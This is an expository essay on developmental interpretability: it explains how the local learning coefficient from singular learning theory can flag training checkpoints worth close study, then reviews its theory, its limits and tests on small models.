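# Detect, then interpret: finding the moments in training that repay close study

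## The two-step method and what would count against it

Developmental interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal structure forms during training. It grew out of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a network computes and which of its parts do the computing. Most mechanistic work starts with the finished network, while developmental work starts with the training run. In one two-step method, researchers first compute a general measure across the whole run to find the stretches where something changed, then analyze those stretches in detail.

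Suppose a team trains a small language model for 50,000 steps and saves a copy of its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) every 100 steps. This produces 500 copies, called checkpoints. Each is a complete model that the team can load, test and examine internally, but the internal examination is too slow to do for all 500, so the team has to choose which checkpoints to study closely.

The obvious guide is the loss, the score that training reduces. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the loss measures how little probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large amount of text. It usually falls smoothly during training. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, warn that individual capabilities often change abruptly even while this average falls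 smoothly. For example, if a new skill matters for one token in a thousand and lowers the loss on those tokens by 4 units, the average falls by only 0.004. If the model learns many such skills at different times, the small drops add up to what looks like a smooth slope. A smooth loss curve is therefore poor evidence that no capability changed abruptly.

### What there is to find inside a checkpoint

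Modern language models are transformers. At each position in the text a transformer keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Two kinds of part do the adding. Multi-layer perceptrons transform the information at one position. Attention heads carry information between positions. For each position *t*, a head uses learned matrices to compute a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The weight that position *t* gives to position *s* grows with the match between query and key:

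weight(*t*, *s*) = softmax over *s* of (*q*ₜ · *k*ₛ / √*d*),

where *d* is the length of the key and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then adds the weighted values, after one more learned matrix, to the stream at position *t*.

Induction heads are the best-known example of a head with an identifiable function. Given the sequence A B C A B, a model with an induction head predicts C, because C followed B earlier. In the standard account, this takes two heads in successive layers. A previous-token head marks each position with the token before it. The induction head, in the later layer, matches the current B against those marks, gives most of its weight to the position that holds C, and raises the probability of C. Barez and colleagues recount a 2022 study in which Catherine Olsson and her co-workers followed this mechanism through training. Early checkpoints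 predicted from token frequencies and gained nothing from the repetition. Then, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, induction heads formed and the models became much better at using earlier context. The loss curve has only a small bump over the same window.

These two heads form a small circuit, a set of connected parts that jointly carry out a computation. Researchers support a claim about a circuit by intervening on it, for instance by switching off a head and checking whether the behaviour disappears. A probe is a simpler tool, often a small classifier trained on the network's internal activations to detect one kind of information, such as a word's grammatical role. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but an intervention is needed to show whether the network uses it.

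A team also cannot analyse one checkpoint and assume the result holds for its neighbours. The heads that carry out an algorithm may change while the algorithm survives, and Barez and colleagues cite work in which induction heads later turned into heads of another type. An explanation that holds at checkpoint 300 is only a hypothesis about checkpoint 400. The work of close analysis therefore grows with the number of checkpoints, and on the largest models even one can be too much to analyse. Most researchers settle for the last checkpoint. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which calls for a science of training dynamics, observes that most circuit analysis covers a single model and often a single checkpoint. *LensLapse* (2026), which presents a browser tool for stepping through training history, makes the same point about interpretability software.

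### The two steps

The first step needs a skill-agnostic detector, a quantity that can reveal a change before anyone has named the skill or circuit that changed. Researchers compute it at every checkpoint, plot it against training time, and apply a rule that turns the curve into boundaries, which gives them a short list of flagged intervals. The first full application to transformers was *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024). It estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of how freely the weights can vary without changing the loss, and drew boundaries where the LLC curve levelled off. Other detectors use the losses on individual examples or the model's outputs.

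In the second step, the team asks what changed. It can compare the checkpoints on either side of an interval, find the tokens whose predictions improved or got worse, run probes, score the attention heads for known patterns, and then switch off parts of the network to test the resulting explanation. This step reintroduces human hypotheses. Detectors can show when to look, and some also show where in the network, but none describes the new mechanism. If none of the team's probes suits the change, the flagged interval stays unexplained.

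The method is attractive because, with five flagged intervals and three checkpoints examined in each, our hypothetical team would analyze 15 models instead of 500. Whether that is a real saving depends on how much work the detector takes and how much of what matters happens outside the five intervals.

It is less settled which moment within an interval is worth close study. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician and one of the method's originators, guessed in a comment on the original proposal that the transition itself contains the information needed to understand a structure, so there is no need to replay training step by step. A March 2024 post, *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, favours the boundaries between stages, because some structure or behaviour has just finished forming there. Checkpoint spacing limits either choice, since no detector can separate events that fall between the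 same two checkpoints. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) used ten published checkpoints for each of three models with about a billion parameters. In one of them, Pythia 1B, induction appeared at the same 6-billion-token checkpoint as attention sinks, which are heads that put most of their weight on the first token. The paper acknowledges that these may be two separate transitions that more closely spaced checkpoints would distinguish.

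The main alternative is hypothesis-driven tracking, in which a team picks a skill or circuit in advance, builds a test for it, and runs the test at every checkpoint. This usually reveals more about the chosen target than a general detector does, but it reveals nothing about changes that nobody thought to test for.

### Where the method comes from

Naomi Saphra, who studies the training dynamics of language models, had already made the broader case for looking at training. In The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), she criticised methods that look only at a model's final state, comparing them to explanations of animal traits that leave out evolution. A structure in a finished network may be vestigial, useful early in training but unused by the end. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), she gave the example of image classifiers, some of which develop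 neurons that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. These neurons look essential, yet performance improves when researchers prevent them from forming.

Her remedy was to run the same analysis on several intermediate checkpoints as on the final one. She had needed to do this in her own work, where her co-authors had found that text classifiers trained from different random starting points fell into clusters that generalised differently. One cluster might merely have held models that were slower to train. The intermediate checkpoints showed that many runs became more firmly attached to their cluster as training went on, while some moved to the better one. The proposal has no detector, so the researcher chooses the checkpoints. The overhead is low because the analysis already exists.

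Four researchers brought together by singular learning theory (SLT), Sumio Watanabe's mathematical theory of learning in models such as neural networks, set out the two-step method in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, an agenda posted on 12 July 2023 (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023). They credit Saphra with much the same basic idea. In a comment on the post, Jesse Hoogland wrote that the agenda differed from her proposal mainly in emphasizing phase transitions as SLT describes them.

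In its modest form, the agenda aims to detect when structure changes during training, localise the change to a subset of the weights, and relate it to the other computations the network performs at that point. Its proponents argue that this information can guide evaluations and interpretability tools on "when and where to look", and so make safety work more efficient. The more ambitious aim is to intervene in training. *Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, 2023) lists preventing the sudden onset of dangerous capabilities among the goals, and the agenda mentions aborting a run when a bad transition appears.

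The plan began with six months of sanity checks. The group would collect examples of transitions, starting with a toy network and induction heads, and then move to networks from several domains whose final structure was already known. They would use a range of measures to detect transitions in each network and create checkpoints at those transitions. They would sort the weights at each transition into those that carried the change, those that controlled it and those that played no part. Then they would apply mechanistic interpretability to the checkpoints and compare the results with the structures in the final network. New tools would follow in a second phase.

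Testing detectors on known changes is the right place to start, since otherwise nobody could tell a good detector from a bad one. But success on these tests is retrospective, because it matches a signal to a change that researchers had already identified. Finding a change that nobody had described is a harder test, and predicting one before it happens is harder still.

### Two meanings of "phase transition"

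The agenda relies on the term "phase transition", which people use loosely to mean any rapid qualitative change during training. Barez and colleagues use it even more broadly, for qualitative shifts in behaviour or in internal representations, without assuming that the two coincide or that either is discontinuous. They have good reason to avoid these assumptions. In grokking, where a small network memorises its training examples and only much later starts to generalise, the circuit that generalises grows gradually during the long plateau before test performance jumps. In some controlled settings, many attention heads gradually acquire induction-like behaviour, and their combined effect produces the sharp change in the model as a whole.

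The strict sense comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner does not follow one set of weights *w* through training. It assigns a probability to every possible set and revises those probabilities as data arrive. After *n* samples the revised distribution, the posterior, is proportional to

exp(−*n* *L*ₙ(*w*)) φ(*w*),

where *L*ₙ is the average loss on the samples and φ is the distribution the learner started from. As *n* grows, small differences in loss count for more. At certain critical values of *n* most of the probability can shift quickly from one region of weights to another, and Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, call this a Bayesian phase transition. The variable that drives it is the amount of data, and it happens to a distribution over networks.

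A training run uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts a single set of weights in small steps to reduce the loss on small batches of data. Chen and colleagues call a plateau in the loss followed by a drop a dynamical transition, and they conjecture that Bayesian transitions underlie dynamical ones. Hoogland and colleagues make a similar conjecture about most of what the deep learning literature calls phase transitions, but concede that physics has no concept of a phase transition for a single particle, which is what one SGD run resembles. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who reviewed the agenda on the forum LessWrong, listed the relation between SGD and ideal Bayesian inference among the theory's missing pieces. An S-shaped curve in a training log is not enough to establish a transition in the strict sense.

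The strict sense matters little for whether the two-step method works. If a detector flags an interval and circuit analysis finds a new mechanism there, the method has worked, whatever the posterior was doing. The strict sense does matter for explaining why anyone should expect a measure drawn from SLT to respond to structures that nobody has named. The vocabulary has also loosened. By March 2024, *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* used the terms "stages" and "milestones", because the loss of a realistic language model does not pass through a series of plateaus and its gradients never come close to vanishing.

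The meaning of "developmental interpretability" has also shifted. In October 2025 Hoogland distinguished it from what he called interpretability over time. He reserved the first term for a specific procedure, which models SGD as an idealised Bayesian process, uses SLT to derive predictions and measuring tools for that process, and applies these to real training runs to discover new developmental phenomena. Interpretability over time is the wider practice of applying any interpretability technique throughout training, and it doesn't require SLT. Barez and colleagues instead divide the field by purpose, separating the explanation of development from prediction and control. Researchers can detect first and interpret afterwards on either side of both distinctions. A detector built from per-example losses serves the same function as one built from the LLC, and the same questions apply to it.

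### Why sudden changes matter for safety

The agenda focused on transitions partly for convenience, since they exist, ought to be easy to spot, and may recur across networks. A commenter who posts as johnswentworth thought this undersold the case. A model changes slowly between transitions, so outside observers can see where its behaviour is heading and have time to react. That extrapolation fails at a transition, so a safety team most needs to catch these moments, regardless of how much of the network's knowledge forms in them.

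Barez and colleagues similarly argue that if a capability can appear after a little more training, tests on an intermediate checkpoint offer limited assurance about the final model. I find this a persuasive reason to want detectors, but it leaves two gaps. First, detectors might miss a dangerous tendency that builds up gradually, so slow change is safe only if someone is measuring the behaviour that is changing. Second, detectors might not give enough warning. Murfet reported that, in the group's limited experience, SLT measures indicated a transition earlier than training or test performance did, but he did not know whether that was early enough to catch a structure as it began to form. Barez and colleagues also say that nearly all the evidence that internal changes give advance notice of behavioural ones is retrospective.

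### Four ways to fail

Hoogland and colleagues listed the simplest ways their programme could be wrong. Transitions might be too infrequent, too frequent, too large or too isolated. That list is a fair standard for judging the evidence.

Transitions are too infrequent for the method to work if only a small fraction of the important structure forms in them. Induction heads, for example, might form with a clear marker while almost everything else accumulates without one. The authors claimed only that enough knowledge arrives in transitions to organise the study of a network around them, not that all of it does. Research summarised by Barez and colleagues already gives some reason for worry, because it found that language models acquire linguistic knowledge early and quickly, but factual and commonsense knowledge slowly. A direct test would count how many of the structures known to exist in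 a final model formed inside flagged intervals.

The opposite failure is a run with so many transitions that flagging them doesn't narrow down which moments to study. This could happen if models learn thousands of small skills, each abruptly. Biderman and colleagues cite work that split the loss by type of example and found discrete breakthroughs that the smooth total had hidden. A coarse detector avoids this problem because it responds only to the largest events, but it may then miss the changes that matter for safety. A team can therefore trade one of the first two failures for the other just by moving the detector's threshold.

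If each transition involves most of the network, the team knows when to look but still has to reinterpret the whole model every time. The agenda counters this concern with evidence that learning is in some sense local. Models can reach excellent performance even when training can move the weights in only a very few directions, and many networks still work after researchers prune a large share of their weights. I think this evidence is weaker than it looks, because a single direction in weight space can involve every weight, so a low-dimensional change need not be confined to a few heads.

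A larger hope is that the full sequence of transitions could serve as a rough record of how the final network was built. If the structures that form in transitions are isolated and do not fit together, researchers could not read the sequence this way. The two-step method would still keep most of its value, because a circuit that helps a model deceive its users is worth finding even if it connects to nothing else that researchers understand.

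All four failures concern the transitions themselves. Even when useful transitions are common, a detector can fail by flagging intervals in which nothing of interest happened or by missing ones in which something did. Good agreement with known events does not rule this out, because researchers who search a flagged interval hard enough will usually find some metric that moved. A better test is to have another team spend the same hours, with the same probes, on evenly spaced checkpoints. The detector has helped only if the researchers using it find more than that team does.

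## Why the geometry of the loss might reveal unnamed structure

A detector that doesn't assume a particular skill must measure something that would change when any skill formed. One candidate, from singular learning theory (SLT), is how freely the weights can vary without raising the loss. Changing a group of weights does no harm before the network uses them, but most changes raise the loss once the network relies on them. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures this freedom, which should therefore shrink when a new structure forms, whatever that structure does.

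Even a tiny network can make the same predictions with many different weights. Suppose a network multiplies its input *x* by a weight *a* and then by a weight *b*, so its output is *abx*, and suppose the right answer is always zero. The squared error is proportional to *a*²*b*², so the network is perfect whenever either weight is zero, whatever the other weight is. Statisticians call a model regular if different weights always give different predictions and every small change to the weights alters those predictions to first order, and singular otherwise. Neural networks are singular, so the standard formulas of classical statistics, which assume regular models, do not hold for them.

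### Measuring volume near a minimum

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, defined the LLC by asking how much of the nearby weight space does almost as well as a minimum. Let *w*\* be a local minimum of *L*, the loss averaged over the whole data distribution, and let *B* be a small ball around *w*\* in which no point has a lower loss. For a tolerance ε, let *V*(ε) be the volume of the points in *B* whose loss exceeds *L*(*w*\*) by less than ε. As ε shrinks towards zero,

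*V*(ε) ≈ *c* ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(*m*−1),

where *c* is a constant, *m* is a whole number called the multiplicity, and the exponent λ is the LLC. When *m* = 1 the logarithmic factor disappears. The two-weight network above has *m* = 2, because two lines of perfect solutions cross at the origin. Within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, and with the loss taken as *a*²*b*², the low-loss area is 4√ε (1 + ½ log 1/ε), so λ = 1/2.

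Watanabe's original learning coefficient described the lowest loss anywhere in weight space. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) points out that researchers rarely have access to such global minima, so the local version is the practical one.

Three losses with two weights show how the exponent behaves:

| Loss | Area with loss below ε | λ | Shrinkage when ε falls 10,000-fold | Hessian at the origin |
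|---|---|---|---|---|
| *w*₁² + *w*₂² | πε | 1 | 10,000-fold | 2s on the diagonal |
| *w*₁⁴ + *w*₂⁴ | about 3.7 √ε | 1/2 | 100-fold | all zeros |
| *w*₁²*w*₂⁴ | about 8 ε^(1/4) | 1/4 | about 10-fold | all zeros |

For the first loss, the low-loss region is a disc of radius √ε. For the second, it is a rounded square whose width in each direction scales as ε^(1/4), so its area scales as √ε. For the third, it is a cross, because the loss is zero along both axes. Inside the square from −1 to 1, the arm along the *w*₁ axis narrows to a half-width of ε^(1/4) at its ends, and the other arm narrows to √ε. As ε shrinks, the wider arm accounts for most of the area, so it determines the exponent.

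The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is the usual tool for measuring how flat a minimum is, but it cannot distinguish the last two losses at the origin. For *w*₁⁴ + *w*₂⁴, the diagonal entries are 12*w*₁² and 12*w*₂², and the others are zero. For *w*₁²*w*₂⁴, the second derivatives are 2*w*₂⁴, 12*w*₁²*w*₂² and 8*w*₁*w*₂³. All of these are zero at the origin, so any statistic computed from the two matrices, such as the trace, the rank or the largest eigenvalue, is the same for both losses. Yet the first loss has a single isolated minimum, while the minima of the second form two lines.

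When the loss splits into separate terms for each weight, Hoogland and colleagues explain that a weight that enters quadratically contributes 1/2 to the LLC, one that enters as a fourth power contributes 1/4, and an unused weight contributes nothing. A model with *d* weights therefore has an LLC of at most *d*/2. The steepness of the bowl does not affect the LLC, since *aw*₁² + *bw*₂² + *cw*₃² has an LLC of 3/2 for any positive *a*, *b* and *c*. For this reason, they advise against thinking of the LLC as the breadth of a basin.

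The LLC also measures complexity in bits. Specifying a smaller low-loss region within the ball takes more bits, and Lau and colleagues show that halving an already small tolerance adds about λ bits. They also prove that a smooth, reversible change of coordinates leaves λ unchanged. This is useful in a detector, because rescaling the weights alone shouldn't register as learning.

A flat LLC curve is weak evidence that a network's computation stayed the same, because the LLC is a single total in which opposing changes can cancel. If a network brings 20 idle weights into use while 20 others fall idle, and the loss depends quadratically on each weight in use, its LLC does not change. Hoogland and colleagues expect only "macroscopic" changes, such as the emergence of in-context learning (the use of earlier text to improve later predictions), to stand out in the curve.

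### Why more data favours a more complex solution

SLT's explanation of why training should pass through stages concerns the Bayesian posterior, which after *n* samples is proportional to exp(−*n* *L*ₙ(*w*)) φ(*w*). The free energy *F* of a neighbourhood *W* around a minimum *w*\* is the negative logarithm of the integral of this expression over *W*. Neighbourhoods with lower free energy hold more of the posterior probability.

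Watanabe's free energy formula gives the leading terms for large *n*:

*F* ≈ *n* *L*ₙ(*w*\*) + λ log *n*.

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second, which comes from the volume law, penalises complexity. After *n* samples, weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by much less than 1/*n* are almost as probable as the minimum, while those whose loss exceeds it by much more than 1/*n* are negligible. The neighbourhood's probability is therefore roughly exp(−*n* *L*ₙ(*w*\*)) times the volume *V*(1/*n*), which shrinks like *n* to the power −λ. Taking the negative logarithm of this probability gives the formula, apart from smaller terms that depend on the multiplicity and φ.

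Now compare two solutions. Solution B has a loss 0.01 lower than solution A, but its LLC is 50 higher, perhaps because B makes quadratic use of 100 weights that A leaves idle. The difference in free energy is

*F*(B) − *F*(A) = −0.01 *n* + 50 log *n*,

with natural logarithms. At 50,000 samples this is about +41, so A holds *e*⁴¹ times as much probability as B. The two are equal when *n* = 5,000 log *n*, which happens near *n* = 54,500. At 60,000 samples the difference is about −50 and B is overwhelmingly favoured. The shift from 99% on A to 99% on B takes only about 1,000 samples, although nothing about either solution has changed. The smaller terms can move the date. If the starting distribution gave B's neighbourhood *e*¹⁰ times less weight, the crossing would come about 1,100 samples later.

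This is the strict sense of a phase transition, and it is the theoretical reason for the two-step method. A learner going through such transitions would stay at one minimum, move quickly to a more accurate and more complex one, and stay there for a time. Hoogland and colleagues expect the changes to be more gradual in larger models, with brief pauses between them, so they place stage boundaries where the LLC curve levels off.

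### Estimating the coefficient from one checkpoint

Nobody can compute *V*(ε) for a network with millions of weights, so Lau and colleagues estimate λ from how much the loss rises when noise disturbs the weights.

1. Load the checkpoint's weights, *w*\*, and record their loss, *L*ₙ(*w*\*), on a sample of *n* examples.
2. Start a noisy sampler at *w*\*. The usual choice is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles ordinary training with added noise. At each step it changes the current weights *w* by

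   (η/2) [−*n*β ∇*L*ₘ(*w*) + γ(*w*\* − *w*)] + noise.

Here η is both the step size and the variance of the noise, *L*ₘ is the loss on a small batch of *m* examples (this *m* is unrelated to the multiplicity), and ∇*L*ₘ is its gradient. The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the loss guides the sampler, and γ sets how strongly the tether pulls the sampler back towards the checkpoint.
3. Average the loss over the weights the sampler visits, usually after discarding the early steps.
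4. Subtract the starting loss and multiply by *n*β.

In symbols, the estimate is

λ̂(*w*\*) = *n*β [E *L*ₙ(*w*) − *L*ₙ(*w*\*)],

where E is the average over a distribution proportional to exp(−*n*β *L*ₙ(*w*) − (γ/2)‖*w* − *w*\*‖²), and ‖*w* − *w*\*‖ is the distance from the checkpoint. In a degenerate region the sampler easily finds other weights with low loss, so the average rises little and the estimate is small.

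The multiplication by *n*β follows from the volume law. If *V*(ε) grows like ε^λ, the amount of weight space with an excess loss close to ε grows like ε^(λ−1). Without the tether, the sampler's chance of visiting any given part of that space falls as exp(−*n*βε). The average excess loss is then λ/(*n*β), so multiplying it by *n*β gives λ.

Lau and colleagues derived the same estimator from the free energy formula. Rearranging the formula gives λ as approximately (*F* − *n* *L*ₙ(*w*\*)) / log *n*, but *F* is too hard to compute. Watanabe had shown in 2013 that the average of *n* *L*ₙ under a posterior with β = 1/log *n* matches *F* in its leading terms. Substituting that average for *F* gives the estimator.

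This recipe approximates the definition in several ways. SGLD takes discrete steps with noisy gradients, whereas the theory behind it describes a continuous process. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) lists SGLD's behaviour in singular models among the open problems. The temperature also matters, because the LLC describes the limit of tiny ε, while the sampler explores weights with an excess loss of around λ/(*n*β), which may not be tiny. For their small language model, Hoogland and colleagues set *n*β to 21.7, and the estimate rose by about 58 over training. The average excess loss in the samples must therefore have grown by about 2.7, while training lowered the loss itself by only about 4.5. At that setting, the sampler explores well beyond the immediate surroundings of the checkpoint.

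For most networks, nobody knows the true value, so estimates can't be checked against it. Lau and colleagues therefore recommend comparing estimates between models that share a context rather than relying on their absolute values. Such comparisons are enough for detection, which only involves finding changes along a single run.

### Gradient descent is not Bayesian inference

The transition in the worked example occurred in a posterior, which compares all regions of weight space at once. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves a single set of weights, and only as the local slope and its own noise determine. Bayesian transitions also occur as *n* grows, while an LLC curve usually keeps *n*β fixed and follows the weights as they move. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) describes Bayesian learning as the best understood method for singular models, and treats the endpoint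 of an SGD run as the product of a different method.

In the 2023 agenda, Hoogland and colleagues argued that the two kinds of transition must be related because the geometry of the loss shapes both the path of SGD and the posterior. Murfet made the argument more specific in an online exchange. He granted that the link is "not obvious", but noted that critical points of the loss (points where its gradient vanishes) dominate the phases of Bayesian learning and may also dominate an SGD trajectory. One can then ask whether a Bayesian transition underlies any observed transition.

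A common cause is a reason to look for a correspondence, but it doesn't establish one. Two processes can respond to the same landscape in different ways, and SGD may never reach the region where the posterior concentrates. Liam Carroll, who wrote a series of introductory posts on SLT, made the same distinction. He said that the posterior concentrates on points with a low learning coefficient, provided they are accurate enough, but answered "We don't know yet!" to the question of whether SGD finds them too.

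There is now some evidence that training settings influence how degenerate a solution SGD reaches. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum, which is a tendency to keep moving in the same direction. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower LLC estimates and better test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. The Bayesian formula leaves out these effects, because a posterior has no learning rate or momentum.

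*Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) is the most direct attempt to close the gap. It models late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which the LLC describes the shape of the pores. A highly degenerate region gives the weights a large volume to move through, which would explain why SGD is slow to leave it. If the process reaches a steady state, the probability of finding SGD at weights *w* within a local region is proportional to exp(−*L*(*w*)/*D*), where *D* measures how fast the weights diffuse in that region and depends on the LLC. This is a tempered posterior, in which the loss counts for more or less than it would under Bayes' rule.

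To test this, they trained many identical small networks on a toy classification task and sorted the solutions into clusters. SGD solutions fell in one cluster more often than the approximate posterior predicted. After they corrected for accessibility, the two distributions nearly coincided, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of mismatch that is zero for identical distributions) of 0.009. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because they chose a length scale in the correction by comparing the predicted SGD distribution with the observed one. However, the SGD solutions did concentrate at lower LLC values, as the theory predicts.

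Several restrictions limit the theory's use for the detection method. It doesn't explicitly cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight. It also assumes an approximate steady state, and in the abstract of the 2026 conference version Hennick and De Baerdemacker narrow the main claim to plain SGD and add the words "if it exists". The derivation also requires the LLC to be roughly constant across the region, which they say tends to hold away from phase transitions. The correspondence is therefore less well supported at the transitions, where a detector has to work.

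The detector can still succeed without this theory, provided that changes in the LLC estimate coincide with changes in structure, which experiments can test. But without the correspondence, we lose the reason to expect the detector to succeed in networks where nobody has checked.

### Checkpoints that are not minima

The LLC is defined at a minimum, and a checkpoint from the middle of training is rarely at one. If the loss decreases in some direction from *w*\*, the region with loss below *L*(*w*\*) + ε includes everything downhill, so its volume does not shrink to zero with ε and the definition fails.

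The estimator still returns a number, but it may be negative. Suppose the loss near a checkpoint is a straight slope with gradient *g*. The sampler drifts downhill until the tether holds it, and the formula gives −(*n*β*g*)²/γ. The true LLC is never negative, so a negative estimate is a sign that the sampler has found weights with lower loss than the checkpoint's. Strengthening the tether by raising γ reduces the problem, because γ is in the denominator. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training this way. They also cite earlier evidence that the estimator recovers the right values at solutions found by SGD, which may not be exact minima, and that it behaves sensibly at other points in training.

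The remedy has a cost, which a simple bowl with loss *aw*² makes visible. Its LLC is 1/2 whatever the value of *a*, but the tethered sampler returns

*n*β*a* / (2*n*β*a* + γ).

With no tether, the estimate is 1/2. With γ = 2*n*β*a*, it is 1/4, the value for a fourth-power direction. As the tether tightens further, the estimate becomes proportional to the curvature, *a*. A strongly tethered estimate therefore becomes more like the Hessian measures that the LLC was meant to improve on.

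This matters most for rare skills. Suppose *n*β = 20 and γ = 100, close to the values Hoogland and colleagues used for their two-layer language model. A direction with *a* = 10 contributes 0.4 to the estimate. If the same weight affects only one token in a thousand, its effect on the average loss is a thousand times smaller, so *a* = 0.01 and the contribution falls to 0.002. The two directions count equally in the definition. With a million examples and β = 1/log *n*, the value from Watanabe's 2013 result, *n*β would be about 72,000 and the rare skill would contribute 0.47. But such a high value forces the sampler to take very small steps, so practitioners use lower ones. The practical estimator therefore gives little weight to a capability that matters on few inputs, which may be what a safety team wants to catch.

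Nobody fully understands what the LLC estimate means when a checkpoint is not at a critical point. Hoogland and colleagues speculate that the procedure may be measuring the LLC of some other function, for which the checkpoint is a critical point. Until this is settled, an LLC curve from the middle of training is best read as the response of a sampler tethered to each checkpoint and measured in the same way each time. That response can still help detect a change, but the theorems that hold for λ don't carry over to it.

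### When the coefficient falls

In the worked transition, the posterior moved to a solution with lower loss and a higher LLC. Considering only the two leading terms of the free energy, this is the only kind of move that can happen as *n* grows. If solution C has a lower LLC than A and the same loss or less, it has lower free energy at every sample size, so a Bayesian learner would prefer C from the start and never switch to it from A. This pattern fits the theory of deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear steps between layers and learn progressively more complex approximations of the data.

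Hoogland and colleagues found stages of falling LLC in both of the transformers they studied, and they say that existing theories of development do not account for them. They note that a fall in the LLC at constant loss would still lower the free energy. That favors a simpler solution once training has reached a complicated one, but it doesn't explain the timing. A plausible reading is that SGD first finds a needlessly complex solution because it is easier to reach, then simplifies it later. There is a precedent in grokking, where networks also simplify late in training. This reading gives up part of the Bayesian account, because it depends on the path that training took and the posterior does not.

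A fall in the LLC can mark an interval for study just as a rise can. But if weights shrink until the output no longer depends on them, the LLC drops whether or not the network has reorganised its computation in an interesting way. A team studying a fall also has less theory to guide its search for what changed than a team studying a rise.

### Kosoy's objections

Vanessa Kosoy reviewed the agenda largely favourably, calling it one of the most interesting in AI alignment and praising it for trying to understand deep learning "head on". Her reservations included more than the gap between SGD and Bayesian inference, and none of the authors replied to them in that thread.

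She proposed a research direction to address that gap. Ideal Bayesian inference is computationally intractable, so a theory of real training should replace it with something a computer can run, either SGD itself or a sampler that approaches the Bayesian answer in the limit. She wondered whether some geometric quantity controls how long such a sampler takes to settle, much as the learning coefficient controls how much data is needed. The agenda's earlier common-cause argument doesn't cover running time. Hennick and De Baerdemacker come closer by relating the LLC to the speed at which SGD spreads through a region, but they leave the time SGD takes to reach equilibrium to future work.

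Kosoy's second missing piece is about architecture. The free energy formula applies to a very broad class of singular models, so it cannot explain by itself why transformers learn so well. She suggested that the answer might come from some universal property of good architectures, or from a relation between the learning coefficient and other measures of simplicity. There has been some progress on the second suggestion. Lau and colleagues motivated the LLC by counting bits, and *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) links it to minimum description length, the principle that the best model is the one that allows the shortest description of the data. But this link is also general. It doesn't single out transformers or explain why their degeneracy should follow the boundaries of circuits that a human could recognise, as the second step of the method requires.

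She also doubted that phase transitions should be the central object of study. SLT might explain how networks generalise to new data whether or not their training has transitions. She would put more weight on that, because alignment methods must work in circumstances that training did not cover. The two-step method depends much more than SLT does on the agenda's working hypothesis that enough structure forms in transitions. If every skill formed gradually, a theory of generalisation could still succeed, but a detector would have few distinct intervals to flag.

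## Tests on small models whose solutions are known

The cleanest way to test whether the LLC estimate changes when a network acquires new structure is to use tasks simple enough that experimenters can work out the possible solutions independently. They can then determine when a run switches solutions without using the LLC, and check whether the estimate changed at the same time. They can also check whether it changed when no switch occurred, and whether they learned anything from it that the ordinary training score didn't show.

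Four studies come close to this design, all using the LLC estimate as the detector. Chen and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, used transformers that infer a linear rule from examples. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained transformers to sort numbers. Chris Elliott and colleagues, in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, applied the test to an agent that learns from rewards.

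| Study | Network | Check that did not use the LLC | What the LLC estimate did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Autoencoder, 18 parameters | Shape formed by the weights, and the exact loss of each shape | Rose at each observed switch |
| Carroll and colleagues | Two-layer transformer, 2.65 million parameters | Error on unfamiliar tasks, and comparison with two known formulas | Spiked at the switch for some training sets but not others |
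| Urdshals and Urdshals | One-layer transformer, about 50,000 parameters | Attention heads' matrices, inspected by eye | Fell as the heads divided the work, but missed some later changes |
| Elliott and colleagues | Convolutional network, about 197,000 parameters | Distance between the agent's behaviour and each known strategy | Rose at each switch, then drifted down |

The parameter counts for the sorting model and the agent follow from their published layer sizes.

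### Polygons in an autoencoder

The toy model of superposition, which Nelson Elhage and co-workers introduced in 2022, shows how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. In the version that Chen and colleagues studied in most detail, six inputs pass through two hidden units and the network tries to reconstruct them:

*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*).

Here *W* is a matrix with two rows and six columns, *b* is a list of six biases, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Only one input is active at a time, with a value between 0 and 1. Each column of *W* is an arrow in the plane that represents one input. If two arrows point in similar directions, activating one input also produces a false signal for the other. The network therefore does well when the arrows spread out, and negative biases can cancel the false signals that remain.

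Chen and colleagues derived an exact formula for the loss and proved that regular polygons are critical points. In the pentagon solution, five arrows of equal length point to the corners of a pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input, while the hexagon solution represents all six inputs. The full classification has 18 families, which differ in their number of corners and their biases.

The LLC is known exactly for some of these solutions. The pentagon has a loss of 0.0687 and an LLC of 7, and the hexagon has a loss of 0.0482 and an LLC of 8.5. The LLCs differ because the pentagon has an unused arrow, whose two coordinates and one bias can all vary somewhat without changing the loss. The hexagon fixes these three numbers, and each adds 1/2 to the LLC.

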